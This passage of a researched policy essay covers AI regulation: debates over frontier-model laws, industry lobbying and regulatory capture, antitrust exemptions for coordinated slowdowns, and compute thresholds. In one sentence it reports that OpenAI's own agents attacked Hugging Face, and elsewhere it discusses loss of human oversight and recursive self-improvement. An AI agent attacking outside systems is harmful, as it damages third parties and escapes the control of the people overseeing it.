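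They prefer resilience, a society's capacity to withstand harm and recover. For biological weapons, this means screening orders for synthetic DNA and tracking dangerous materials, which helps whether or not the attacker used AI. For fraudulent email, it means better filters, since a request to a model for a persuasive message can look the same whether it comes from a marketer or a thief. They think many such policies would help however AI develops. They admit that one policy they favour, promoting open models, could make a superintelligence harder to control.

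Building resilience is also slow. By 2026, Kapoor and Narayanan were describing the American government's record on it as underwhelming. If Congress cannot pass a frontier AI law in time, it may also be too slow to protect every rural hospital. Restricting a dangerous model for a few months could give defenders time to prepare, and Kapoor and Narayanan accept this argument for testing before release.

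They also call catastrophic misalignment, in which an advanced AI system acts against its developer's intent with disastrous results, a "speculative" risk. By this they mean that the true risk may be zero and that research could settle the matter. They compare it to the risk from an asteroid that astronomers in early 2025 gave about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, until further measurements resolved the uncertainty. The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* rejects giving such risks lower priority. The asteroid example partly supports this criticism, because astronomers responded to the uncertainty by taking more measurements. Narayanan and Kapoor also want more research on AI. But unlike measuring an asteroid, some research on dangerous AI could increase the risk, because it requires someone to build more capable systems.

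### What they changed in 2026

In a May 2026 essay, Kapoor and Narayanan replied to the journalist Derek Thompson, who thinks AI may justify extraordinary government action. They consider an intervention more extraordinary if it restricts activity before anyone has demonstrated harm, burdens people not directly responsible for the harm, or bypasses normal lawmaking. The more of these features it has, the stronger the justification it needs. Schiff's licensing bill, the MONITOR Act, has the first feature and often the second, but not the third, since Congress would have to pass it.

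They now call export controls on AI chips a "modest intervention" that reasonable people can disagree about. A year earlier, they listed hardware export controls among the nonproliferation policies that governments should reject. They still doubt that the controls keep dangerous abilities out of reach for long.

The bigger change concerns AI that builds AI. In 2025 they thought automation would probably take over AI research gradually, and that the speed of invention was "not directly relevant" to AI's effects. In July 2026, Narayanan (2026) said in *What will be left for us to work on?* that their framework was correct "unless and until" there was a discontinuity, for example through recursive self-improvement. By September he was saying that a fully closed loop, in which AI improves itself without human oversight, was a more important and tractable target for regulation than compute thresholds.

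That rule would govern development inside a laboratory, before anyone has observed the harm. It would still do better on their second test than a ban on open weights, because it would restrict the company running the process, not the public. Narayanan does not think the loop exists yet, and he doubts that it would lead to superintelligence if it did.

*The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) announced in November a research organisation that will measure progress towards self-improvement. Expert reviewers had rejected the papers that AI agents wrote in their first tests of open-ended research. The three researchers expect AI abilities to keep improving quickly, and they still want resilience to be central. They have kept their theory that human institutions limit the pace of change, but have started looking for evidence that would disprove it.

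### Newsom's reasons for the veto

Newsom's complaint about SB 1047 is narrower than theirs. In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) agreed that California could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting. But he insisted that any solution be informed by "an empirical trajectory analysis of AI systems and capabilities". A trajectory analysis is a forecast, so he was asking for better forecasting.

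His main objection was that the bill used a model's size and cost to measure its danger. He warned that smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous, and that the bill covered even basic uses of a large model. This is a version of the claim that ability does not predict harm. The criticism of the threshold is fair, but a bill that misses some dangerous models may still be useful for the ones it covers.

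Newsom did not say how much evidence would have been enough. In a California State Senate press release, Wiener called any suggestion that the bill lacked an empirical basis "patently absurd" and complained that Newsom had called the risks urgent while advising caution. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047*, found the veto hard to reconcile with Newsom's own call for safety protocols, since the bill would mainly have made developers of the most expensive models write, publish and follow them. However, the bill would also have allowed penalties and forbidden some releases.

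### Present harms

The complaint about distraction is a claim about politics, so it could be true even if every forecast were accurate. *Red teaming existential risk from AI*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, makes the same complaint as the AI Now Institute. Michael I. Jordan, a pioneer of machine learning, is more tolerant of speculation. He told Cerf (2026), in *Michael I. Jordan on AI*, that society sometimes needs to talk about far-fetched things, but such talk is "very, very harmful" when it dominates.

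Worry about catastrophe does not appear to have distracted legislators in California and other states from other harms. Newsom signed more than a dozen bills on "specific, known risks" in the 30 days before the veto, and very few of the state AI laws of 2025 concerned frontier developers. Distraction may be a bigger problem in research. Narayanan and Kapoor complain that safety researchers concentrate on harmful abilities and know strikingly little about how criminals use AI.

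They also make a stronger argument than the one about distraction. If AI is a normal technology, they expect its worst effects to include inequality, job losses in some occupations, mass surveillance and concentrated power. A law that limits powerful AI to a few companies to prevent a catastrophe could concentrate power further. This conflict between preventing catastrophe and limiting concentrated power would remain even if legislators had unlimited time. As a review on the legal site Jotwell points out, the argument does not apply to laws on present harms.

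### How far the replies succeed

Supporters of early rules answer that governments often act on probabilities they cannot derive from data. Hickman (2024), who worked for Metaculus, argues in *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment* that probabilities for rare and unique events are useful for policy. For example, governments built treaties and an inspection agency to limit the spread of nuclear weapons, though they had no record of past nuclear wars from which to calculate the risk.

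This reply addresses the claim that catastrophe probabilities have no sound basis, and it shows that a missing reference class does not rule out action. But everyone knew that nuclear weapons worked, while people still dispute whether an uncontrollable AI is possible. Narayanan and Kapoor also accept that people can assign probabilities to unique events. They object to using unexplained probabilities to justify coercion, and the nuclear example does not answer that objection.

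Another reply is that legislators who vote against a rule because the risk is unknowable are still acting as if the risk is too small to justify the rule. Narayanan and Kapoor make their own estimate when they write that restricting AI development is likely to increase the risk of extinction. A reader who commented on their 2024 essay asked how they could know this if forecasts are so unreliable. They give reasons, such as the danger of depending on a few models, but so do the people they criticise.

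The point about betting also applies to capability forecasts, since a government that ignores them is in effect assuming that AI will stay much as it is. But the point does not show which bet is better. Narayanan and Kapoor put the burden of proof on whoever wants to restrict freedom, which is a moral position that evidence about AI cannot settle. A probability of catastrophe is also not enough to justify a particular law. If the chance is 10%, a legislator still needs to know whether the law would reduce it to 9%, leave it unchanged or raise it.

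The most successful reply is that a disclosure rule can be justified on much weaker evidence than a ban. If the danger turns out to be imaginary, a disclosure rule will have wasted some of a developer's time and money, whereas a ban on releasing its model may have put it out of business. For rules that are inexpensive to follow, this reply largely answers the doubts about capability, harm and probability, but it does not support licences or bans. It also does not answer the complaint about distraction, because a disclosure bill takes up legislators' time too. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves recommend transparency duties, incident reports and protection for whistleblowers, so someone who accepts their whole argument can still support a law like SB 53 and oppose the MONITOR Act.

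## Do leading AI companies seek rules that shut out rivals?

A leading company that supports regulation may sincerely fear a catastrophe, so its support does not prove regulatory capture, though critics often cite it as proof. What the companies asked for, and how it burdened them, is better evidence than the fact that they have a motive.

Capture can also mean keeping the rules weak. Kevin Wei and three co-authors interviewed 17 experts on American AI policy for *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024). The experts worried mainly that industry influence would lead to no regulation, weak regulation, or rules that overemphasize some goals. Agenda-setting by companies came up in 15 of the interviews and direct advocacy in 13. These were informed suspicions, and the interviews did not measure how much influence the companies had.

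### The record from 2023 to 2025

The best-known evidence that leading AI companies seek rules to shut out rivals is Altman's 2023 proposal to senators for licences. He also told them that the rules should not slow down small start-ups or open-source projects, and OpenAI soon dropped the idea. In August 2024 the company wrote to Senator Wiener opposing SB 1047, arguing that frontier safety was a matter for the federal government. In May 2025 Altman told another Senate committee that requiring government approval before a release would be disastrous. A company that saw licensing as a way to keep rivals out would probably have kept asking for it.

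Most of the other large companies disliked SB 1047 too. Google and Meta sent Wiener letters raising concerns, and Andreessen Horowitz campaigned loudly against the bill. Anthropic asked for weaker enforcement, got part of what it wanted, and then gave the bill qualified support. Most of the leading companies did not see the bill as protection from competition, even if it would have had that effect.

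In 2025 the main fight was over whether states could regulate AI at all. Republicans put a pause on state AI laws into Trump's tax bill, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. The pause was the top priority for large technology companies including Microsoft and Meta, according to Bloomberg Government's *Senate Votes 99-1 to Strip AI Provision From Trump’s Tax Bill* (2025). Insurance Journal (2025) reported that in December David Sacks, an investor who advises Trump on AI, led a last-minute attempt to add similar language to the annual defence bill. A coalition of technology companies backed the attempt, which Bloomberg Government's *Tech Industry Drive to Block State AI Laws Hits Wall in Congress* (2025) described as an apparent failure.

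Anthropic publicly opposed the pause, and in September 2025 it endorsed SB 53. Because of its revenue threshold, the law would bind Anthropic and spare start-ups. However, it required little change from Anthropic, which already published a safety framework. OpenAI asked Newsom to treat developers as complying with California's rules if they had signed the EU's code of practice or a safety agreement with a federal agency.

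Nvidia cared more about rules on chips than about rules on models. In September 2025 it opposed the GAIN AI Act, a bill requiring chipmakers to serve American buyers before exporting advanced chips to countries such as China.

### Election money and commercial interests

The companies also backed opposite sides in the 2026 elections. Andreessen, Horowitz and the Brockmans helped fund Leading the Future, while Anthropic gave money to the nonprofit behind Public First. Meta set up its own campaign groups in 2025 to support friendly candidates for state office. By the November midterms, safety groups and populist critics of the industry had together outspent Leading the Future's side.

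Strict rules on frontier models would affect each donor and company differently:

| Company | What it could gain | What it could lose |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Fewer challengers at the frontier | Time and money on its own models |
| Anthropic | The same, plus an advantage if the rules match its existing practices | Time and money on its own models |
| Google | An advantage over rivals without its advertising profits | Time and money on its own models |
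| Meta | Little, unless it takes the lead | Freedom to release open weights |
| Nvidia | Customers' trust in AI | Chip sales, if training slows or export controls tighten |
| Andreessen Horowitz | Little, apart from any stakes in leading companies | The value of its start-ups |

Most leading AI companies have lobbied roughly in line with their interests. OpenAI and Google are harder to explain, since they could gain from strict rules but opposed SB 1047. They may have thought the bill would hurt them more than it hurt their rivals.

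### Amodei's proposals

Anthropic asked for much stronger rules in 2026. In a June essay, its CEO, Dario Amodei, wrote that safety advocates, including Anthropic, had focused on measures such as transparency laws and chip export controls because little else seemed possible. He now wanted mandatory tests by qualified third parties and a government agency with the power to block or withdraw dangerous models. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* notes that he compared this to aircraft inspection. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reports that he thought Trump's executive order should go further.

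In July more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies, including some chief executives, signed a statement called *Pacing the Frontier*. According to the office of Representative George Whitesides, they asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to control the pace of automated AI development.

Amodei took up the phrase in his essay of 12 September, which proposed three steps:

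1. Each frontier company gives outside evaluators lasting access like an employee's, so that they can check its safety practices, report incidents and examine how it trains its models.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as anyone can verify compliance.

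Anthropic immediately committed to the first step and asked governments to require it of other companies. *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenAI then promised to slow down as well and paused training of its most capable models. Republican senators blocked attempts to fast-track two safety bills the same month.

On 30 November Amodei published five principles for legislation. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, sets them out:

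- Companies would assess the risks whenever they begin training a new frontier model or start using one internally, and would disclose serious incidents.
- Government agencies or licensed third parties would test frontier models. The government could block a release, or even internal training and use, through a defined procedure that guards against arbitrary decisions.
- Every frontier company would have to admit embedded evaluators.
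- A "speed limit" would prevent full recursive self-improvement, perhaps by making companies wait before they use a much more capable model to improve its successors.
- The law would moderate how fast AI abilities advance across the whole industry.

The last principle could protect a leading company the most, depending on how legislators write it. Suppose the leader scores 100 on some measure of ability and gains 2 points a month, while a challenger scores 90 and gains 4 points a month because imitation is easier than invention. The challenger catches up in five months. If a law limits every company to 2 points a month, the gap stays at 10 points while the law is in force. If the law limits only models more capable than the best existing one, the challenger can catch up as before. Amodei's proposal, as Stanton reports it, does not specify which kind of limit he wants.

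He also wants a crackdown on distillation. This would make it harder for Chinese companies to copy dangerous abilities and would also protect Anthropic's investment from cheaper imitators.

### The antitrust exemption

AI companies that agree among themselves to slow development may break antitrust law, which restricts agreements between competitors to limit what they sell. A government can impose the same limit by law. Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* (2026) argues that a joint decision to restrict new models could be illegal whatever its effects. When courts do consider the effects, public safety has not been a successful defence. Members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, have been too worried about antitrust law even to discuss how to counter distillation.

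In July Schiff, the Democratic senator who later proposed the MONITOR Act, and Jim Banks, a Republican, introduced a bill to create an exemption. The essay's writers had advised them. The *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (Schiff and Banks, 2026) would protect companies that share information about certain security risks. It would also protect agreements to delay or limit the training, release or use of AI. The risks include theft by China and three other countries, help with weapons of mass destruction, damage to critical infrastructure, and a substantial loss of human oversight.

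Companies would have to act for the "exclusive purpose" of reducing these risks and would bear the burden of proving it in court. They would have to notify the Justice Department before any joint delay. The attorney general could ask a court to stop an agreement that would probably increase the risks overall.

Some of the bill's protections for competition are weaker than they look:

- Companies must give notice of a delay, but they don't need approval, and the bill sets no maximum length.
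- The notice is secret, so a start-up harmed by an agreement might not learn its terms without suing.
- The clause that rules out price-fixing, dividing up a market and boycotts applies only to information sharing, not to joint delays.

The test of exclusive purpose concerns the companies' purpose rather than the effect on competition. A sincere safety delay could therefore pass even if it kept prices high, but a price-fixing deal disguised as a safety delay would probably fail.

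The bill would still be a poor way to shut out challengers, since it doesn't oblige anyone to join an agreement. If three leading companies hold back their next models for six months, a challenger that stays out has six months to catch up. Such an agreement is more likely to hurt customers, who would wait longer and perhaps pay more, and start-ups that build products on the leaders' models. If the leaders agreed to offer a new model only to trusted partners, those start-ups might be unable to get an equivalent elsewhere.

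The bill's supporters are also more varied than the charge of regulatory capture would suggest. Google is the only frontier developer among the endorsers listed in *Sens. Schiff and Banks, Reps. Latta and Whitesides Introduce Bipartisan Bill* (Office of Senator Adam Schiff, 2026). The others include the Future of Life Institute and the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which sponsored SB 1047.

The Senate sent the bill, S. 5105, to its Judiciary Committee, according to Policy Soup's *S. 5105 (119th)*. The bill will lapse with the present Congress in January unless both houses pass it first. In June, Latta had also offered a similar exemption for the House defence bill (*Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33*). *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026) reported that senators had secured a narrow version in defence legislation earlier in the year.

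AI companies approached Congress and federal regulators about a broad exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown, and the Trump administration called the request "moat-digging", according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*.

AI companies may not need an antitrust exemption for everything they want to do. Miller's *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* argues that companies already have more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) asked its contributors whether existing law can recognise genuine, narrow safety cooperation. Official guidance might give cautious company lawyers enough confidence to allow more information sharing. But Just Security points out that guidance from federal agencies would not stop private lawsuits or claims under state law. In 2014, officials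 issued guidance on sharing information about cyberattacks, and Congress still had to pass an exemption the next year.

### The White House accord and OpenAI's limits

The accord of 29 September asks companies for four layers of control, as Mascellino describes:

1. Controls that monitor a model's abilities and conduct during training and use.
2. An internal team that checks whether those controls work.
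3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator.
4. A committee of independent directors that receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes the problems.

The accord creates no legal duties, so it does not keep anyone out of the market. The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards, and the accord acknowledges that Congress might eventually make its measures law. If Congress did, six large companies would have written much of that law.

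People on the signatories' side soon disagreed about what the accord meant. Amodei told reporters it was only "a start", while Sacks wrote that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*).

OpenAI published a blueprint for a federal law that included tests for severe risks, outside audits and conditions on government purchases. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) objected that these requirements depend on test methods that do not yet exist. This matters for competition because whoever develops those methods will have a large influence on which companies pass.

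On 30 November, the day Amodei's principles appeared, Altman and Brockman proposed limits on how far AI may exceed human ability. As The Next Web reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026), the laboratories would agree on the limits and raise them over time. A company would have to show its safeguards were adequate before passing each limit. Altman and Brockman wrote that they would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control.

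They suggested measuring ability by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. A perplexity of 10 means that the model's prediction of the next fragment is, on average, as uncertain as a choice among ten equally likely ones. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. He also thought it would push companies towards reinforcement learning, which trains models by rewarding successful actions. A perplexity limit would therefore favour companies that are good at improving models in ways that perplexity does not measure. Kaplan published Anthropic's own figures and offered to collaborate.

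### The critics and the replies

In September, Sacks objected that companies do not need the government's permission to slow down (Bolt, 2026, *David Sacks Just Called Big AI’s Bluff*). He is right about a company that acts alone. Anthropic now waits 14 days after training a model before using it for research to improve later ones, and it has moved the training of its next model from November to January. Neither these changes nor OpenAI's pause required permission.

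But Sacks's objection does not answer the argument that one company's restraint achieves little if the others carry on. Amodei replied in November that a single defector could put the public at risk even if every other company operated safely. If he is right, the remedy is a law that binds every company, which would need no antitrust exemption. Companies need an exemption only if they want to set the pace themselves or cannot wait for Congress.

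The political scientist Dave Karpf thinks Amodei means what he says but should not have a leading role in writing the rules. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), he argues that all of Amodei's proposals benefit Anthropic and that the company can revise them when they get in its way. Amodei's plan would have the government require tests that Anthropic already does, so its rivals would have more to change. Karpf also points out that Amodei was not worried enough to delay selling Anthropic's shares to the public.

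Karpf's best argument concerns the embedded evaluators. Amodei compares them to the supervisors who work inside banks, but banks admit supervisors because the law requires it. An evaluator who earns a fifth as much as the company's employees beside them will eventually want a job there, and one who is paid well by the company's backers is hardly independent. Karpf compares the evaluators to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that audited Enron before the energy company collapsed in a fraud scandal.

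Karpf goes too far when he says Amodei wants to trust the industry to regulate itself, since Amodei asked governments in the September essay to make the evaluators compulsory. In November Amodei wrote that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution". A legal mandate would stop a company from sending the evaluators away, but it would not fix the difference in pay. The SAFE AI Act would go further by using the government's own evaluators.

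Aidan Gomez, chief executive of Cohere, a smaller AI developer, made the most direct complaint about exclusion. Mills (2026), in *AI Safety Regulation Pushed by OpenAI and Anthropic*, quotes him objecting to letting "market-dominant" laboratories "define the rules and safety standards" for everyone. He thought the calls for safety looked like a disguised anti-competitive scheme. Gomez competes with these companies, so he has an interest in making this charge, but the rules might also harm him. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic are reportedly planning their own standards body. Whether smaller companies and open-weight developers get votes in it will be a fairer test of his charge than Amodei's writing.

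The Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, called Anthropic "not a safe AI company" in a statement of 18 November. The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026) reports the centre's argument that Anthropic warns against self-improving AI while racing to build it first. The organisers also cited Anthropic's decision in February to drop its unilateral commitments to pause. By the centre's count, more than 1,000 people signed within a week, including safety researchers and people who want AI to advance faster.

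That is a charge of hypocrisy, and Anthropic could be reckless without planning to keep rivals out. In the essay he published twelve days later, Amodei admitted that leading the field also speeds it up, and said Anthropic had handled this tension imperfectly. He added that the company had often given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission.

### Which acts separate capture from concern

A company that wants to shut out rivals would likely favour requirements that cost small firms more, oppose exemptions for them, and ask for standards it already meets. One that sincerely fears a catastrophe would likely accept rules that slow it down, take some precautions voluntarily, and keep taking them when they become expensive. Many actions are consistent with both motives, such as a crackdown on distillation, which helps security and also protects the leading companies' profits.

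| Act | Does it fit a plan to exclude rivals? | Does it fit sincere concern? |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI proposed licences in 2023 | Yes | Yes |
| OpenAI opposed SB 1047 and later rejected licensing | Poorly | Poorly |
| Meta and Andreessen Horowitz opposed SB 1047 | No | Only if they thought the danger small or the bill ineffective |
| Anthropic endorsed SB 53, which spares small firms | Poorly | Yes, at little cost |
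| Anthropic dropped its commitments to pause | Neither way | Poorly |
| Anthropic delayed a training run by about two months | Poorly | Yes |
| Anthropic asked for a government power to block its own models | Partly | Yes |

The most informative evidence is Amodei's request for a legal power to block models, including those a company uses only internally. He made it even though the administration had, by November, already used export controls to take Anthropic's newest models away from customers. He wanted the power to be subject to a proper procedure, as anyone would after that experience. It would be an odd request from a company that cared only about its market share, since an unfriendly government could use the power against it. A company might still take that risk if it expected to influence the agency in the long run.

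Anthropic has also lost business over safety before. Early in 2026, Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using its technology after it refused to give way in a dispute with the Pentagon about safeguards on its models, The Hill reported. The dispute had nothing to do with rules for rivals, but it is evidence that the company will sometimes give up business for its stated principles.

OpenAI's motives are harder to judge from its record. It supported licensing when that was a distant prospect, opposed binding rules when legislators were close to passing one, and supported limits again after its own agents had attacked Hugging Face. According to Basu, Altman also delayed OpenAI's public share sale until the company could "make confident safety decisions", though OpenAI was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from private investors at the time. The attack may have changed minds at OpenAI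 or made a public commitment to safety more valuable to the company, and its announcements would be the same in either case.

There is therefore little evidence that the leading companies have jointly sought rules to shut out rivals. For most of the period they sought weaker rules, which is closer to what Wei's experts feared. The claim is more plausible for the autumn of 2026, when companies asked for permission to coordinate and began to plan their own standards body. Even then, the evidence shows that they had an opportunity to exclude rivals, not that they intended to.

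A better test would be whether a leading company supports a rule that would take away its lead, such as a limit on the pace of development that applied only to models beyond the existing frontier and let challengers catch up. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has had to take a position on a bill like that. They may have to take one on the SAFE AI Act, which would let federal officials make companies set limits on how fast their models' abilities grow.

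## Can size thresholds spare small and open developers?

Supporters of regulation usually answer the objections about incumbents and open models by proposing to apply the rules only to the largest developers. California, New York and the European Union do this with a compute threshold, a legal cut-off based on the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The two states also set a revenue threshold.

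### What the three laws require

SB 53 (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025) defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. A company that trains one is a frontier developer, and it is a large frontier developer if it and its affiliates also had revenue above $500 million in the previous year.

Every frontier developer must publish a short report with each new frontier model, on matters such as the model's intended uses and any restrictions on them. It must also report critical safety incidents to the state and must not mislead anyone about catastrophic risks. The law defines these as risks of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. Large developers must also publish and follow a safety framework, summarise their risk assessments, and regularly tell state officials about risks from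 models they use internally.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, after the governor signed final amendments in March 2026 (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*). The amendments brought it close to California's SB 53. They adopted that law's revenue threshold and cut the maximum penalties by 90%, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. New York kept some stricter rules. Under the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), a large developer may not operate a frontier model in the state without filing a disclosure statement and paying a share of the cost of the office that enforces the law. The law exempts universities in the state when they do academic research.

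The EU AI Act has two levels of requirements for general-purpose models. Providers must write technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. If a model is trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, the Act presumes that it poses "systemic risk", and its provider must also test it, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect it from theft. The EU can also designate smaller models as systemic risks, as CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* points out.

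| | SB 53 | RAISE Act | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute threshold | 10²⁶ | 10²⁶ | About 10²³ for basic duties, 10²⁵ for the strictest |
| Revenue threshold | $500 million for the main duties | The same | None |
| Deadline for incident reports | 15 days | 72 hours | "Without undue delay" |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | 3% of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
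| Who can change the compute threshold | Legislature | Legislature | European Commission |

The maximum European fine for a company with $20 billion in revenue is $600 million, 600 times the Californian maximum for one violation. The penalty clauses in both state laws mention only large frontier developers. A smaller frontier developer that never publishes its report would break the law but would not face a fine under those clauses.

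### Three developers under the laws

Suppose a start-up with 20 employees downloads an open-weight model and spends $200,000 fine-tuning it. The start-up has no obligations under SB 53 or the RAISE Act, even if the original model is a frontier model, because both laws count only computing power that the developer itself has used or intends to use.

In Europe, the answer depends on how much computing power went into the original model. Under guidelines that the Commission published in 2025, a company that modifies someone else's model takes on a provider's duties if it uses more than a third of that amount. At $100 million for 10²⁶ operations, the price implied by the thresholds in SB 1047, $200,000 buys 2 × 10²³ operations. This is far below the limit if the original took 3 × 10²⁴ operations. But if the original took only 3 × 10²³, the start-up is over the limit and has to document its changes.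 The rule can therefore apply to a small company that heavily modifies a small model, though only for the basic duties.

A laboratory with $2 billion from investors and $50 million in revenue might publish the weights of a model trained with 2 × 10²⁶ operations. In California and New York it would be a frontier developer but not a large one, so it would have to file the short report and the incident reports but would not need a safety framework or risk assessment. It could permanently release one of the most capable models in the world and have fewer duties than a large developer that can withdraw its model at any time. Such a case is plausible because Safe Superintelligence, Thinking Machines Lab and Mistral have each raised billions of dollars on revenues far below those of Anthropic or OpenAI. A laboratory inside Meta or Alibaba would not qualify for the lighter duties, because the revenue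 of affiliates counts.

In Europe, the same laboratory would face the strictest requirements. The EU exempts developers of open-source models from providing technical documentation, but they must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. The exemption does not apply to models with systemic risk. The largest version of Meta's Llama 3.1, from 2024, took about 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations to train, which is above the EU's threshold for systemic risk but well below the two states' thresholds.

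The state laws avoid the problem that made SB 1047 so contentious among open-weight developers. Neither law requires developers to monitor or shut down copies on other people's computers, and neither sets separate duties for derivative models. California's 15-day deadline for reporting an incident starts only when the developer discovers it.

A leading closed company with $20 billion in revenue must meet every requirement in all three places if its models cross the compute threshold. Until recently, most people assumed they would.

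### How to count training compute

Training the 405-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model on 15.6 trillion tokens took 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations, at six operations per parameter for each token. If a model uses only some of its parameters for each token, only those active parameters count.

One can also calculate training compute from the hardware. If 25,000 chips, each capable of 10¹⁵ operations a second, run at 40% of that speed for 100 days, they do about 8.6 × 10²⁵ operations, slightly below the American threshold. Many chips are twice as fast when they use less precise numbers. The same chips could then do 1.7 × 10²⁶ operations in 100 days and put the model over the threshold, because the state laws count all operations equally, whatever their precision.

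Both state laws count the computing power used for later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning toward the total. The EU also counts the computing power a developer uses to generate synthetic training data.

Lawmakers like to measure training compute because a developer can calculate it before training begins, and an outsider can compare the figure with the developer's chips and electricity bills. This makes it an early, simple and verifiable measure, while a test of what a model can do is none of these. SB 53 directs California's Department of Technology to look for these three qualities when it recommends changes to the law's definitions.

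### Why compute may stop tracking ability

Sara Hooker, who then led Cohere's research arm, made the best-known case against compute thresholds in a July 2024 paper. Hooker argued that the relationship between compute and risk was uncertain and changing quickly, and that small models were already beating much larger ones from a year or two before. At the time, no released model was known to have reached 10²⁶ operations, so nobody could see how a threshold set there would work at the frontier. That has changed, and the paper is now mainly of interest as an early statement of three problems.

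One is that developers find better algorithms. If the compute needed to reach a given ability falls by two-thirds each year, a model that takes 10²⁶ operations to train today will take 10²⁵ in just over two years and 10²⁴ in just over four. At the price used above, the cost of training it falls from $100 million to $1 million in those four years, even if chips get no cheaper.

Small developers may not get the full benefit, though. Davidson (2026) explains in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* that many improvements help large training runs more than small ones. In the paper's made-up example, a technique makes a run of 10²⁰ operations 1.1 times as efficient and a run of 10²⁵ four times as efficient. If most improvements are like this, compute will remain a rough guide to which developers are ahead, even as the amount needed for any given ability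 falls.

Distillation is harder to cover with a threshold. Suppose a model with 400 billion active parameters generates a trillion tokens, and a developer uses them to train a model with 30 billion parameters. Generating the tokens takes about two operations per parameter per token, or 8 × 10²³ in total, and training the smaller model takes another 1.8 × 10²³. Even by the EU's broader method, the total is about 10²⁴. The smaller model may have acquired abilities that took the larger one 10²⁶ operations to learn, but no law counts those operations toward the smaller model's total.

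The last problem is the computing power that people use after release, for instance when a user has a model make a hundred attempts and keeps the best. A threshold could not easily count this, because a developer doesn't know at release how much computing power customers will use on a question.

### Kaplan's figures and SB 53

Kaplan's *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) gives the strongest evidence so far that the American threshold is out of date. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, including some that advanced the frontier, and many took far fewer. Kaplan attributes this to rapid progress in algorithms. According to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese account of the statement, Kaplan thinks a developer might in future stay at the frontier without any single training run above 10²⁶,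 even if it put no limit on the pace of its research. Experiments and synthetic data would still require a great deal of compute, but a threshold for single models would not count it.

The figures come from a company that wants a lower threshold, and outsiders cannot check them. But they do include reinforcement learning and other later training, according to a clarification by an Anthropic co-founder cited in *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026).

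SB 53 very probably still covers Anthropic. Anthropic's revenue is far above $500 million, and a company becomes a frontier developer once it starts training a single model above the line of 10²⁶ operations. Kaplan wrote only "most", so Anthropic may have such a model. In a reply to backslashN, Vladimir Nesov guessed that Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, took more than 10²⁶ operations. Nesov also expects the training run that Anthropic postponed to January to be well above the line, in which case it would count as soon as it began.

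However, SB 53's requirements for a safety framework and release reports apply only to a covered company's models that are themselves above the threshold. Anthropic would owe no report on a Claude model that took 8 × 10²⁵ operations to train, even if it outperformed every rival. Only the whistleblower protections go further, covering dangers from any general-purpose model that a frontier developer builds.

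SB 53 adds later training to a model's original total, so a series of small updates could together push the model over the threshold. If Anthropic counted updates separately, its figures may overstate how many Claude models are exempt.

Anthropic publishes safety reports whether or not a law requires them, so the gap may make little practical difference for now. But the legislature passed SB 53 partly because it thought voluntary reporting was inconsistent and insufficient. If Kaplan's prediction is right, a less careful company could lead the field and have no obligations under either state's law. EU law would still cover its models automatically if training them took more than 10²⁵ operations.

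### Lowering the line

The obvious fix is a lower threshold. In June, Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposed a threshold of 10²⁵ operations, combined with a financial test. The rules would apply only to companies with more than $500 million in AI-related revenue or more than $1 billion in AI research and development spending.

In October, David Sacks criticized the lower threshold, saying that a draft bill, which he claimed Anthropic had written, would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley" (24/7 Wall St., *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns*, 2026). At the end of November, he added that 10²⁵ FLOPs was about a hundredth of the compute behind leading models, and that the cost would fall on smaller developers and help richer laboratories (EconoTimes, *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs*, 2026).

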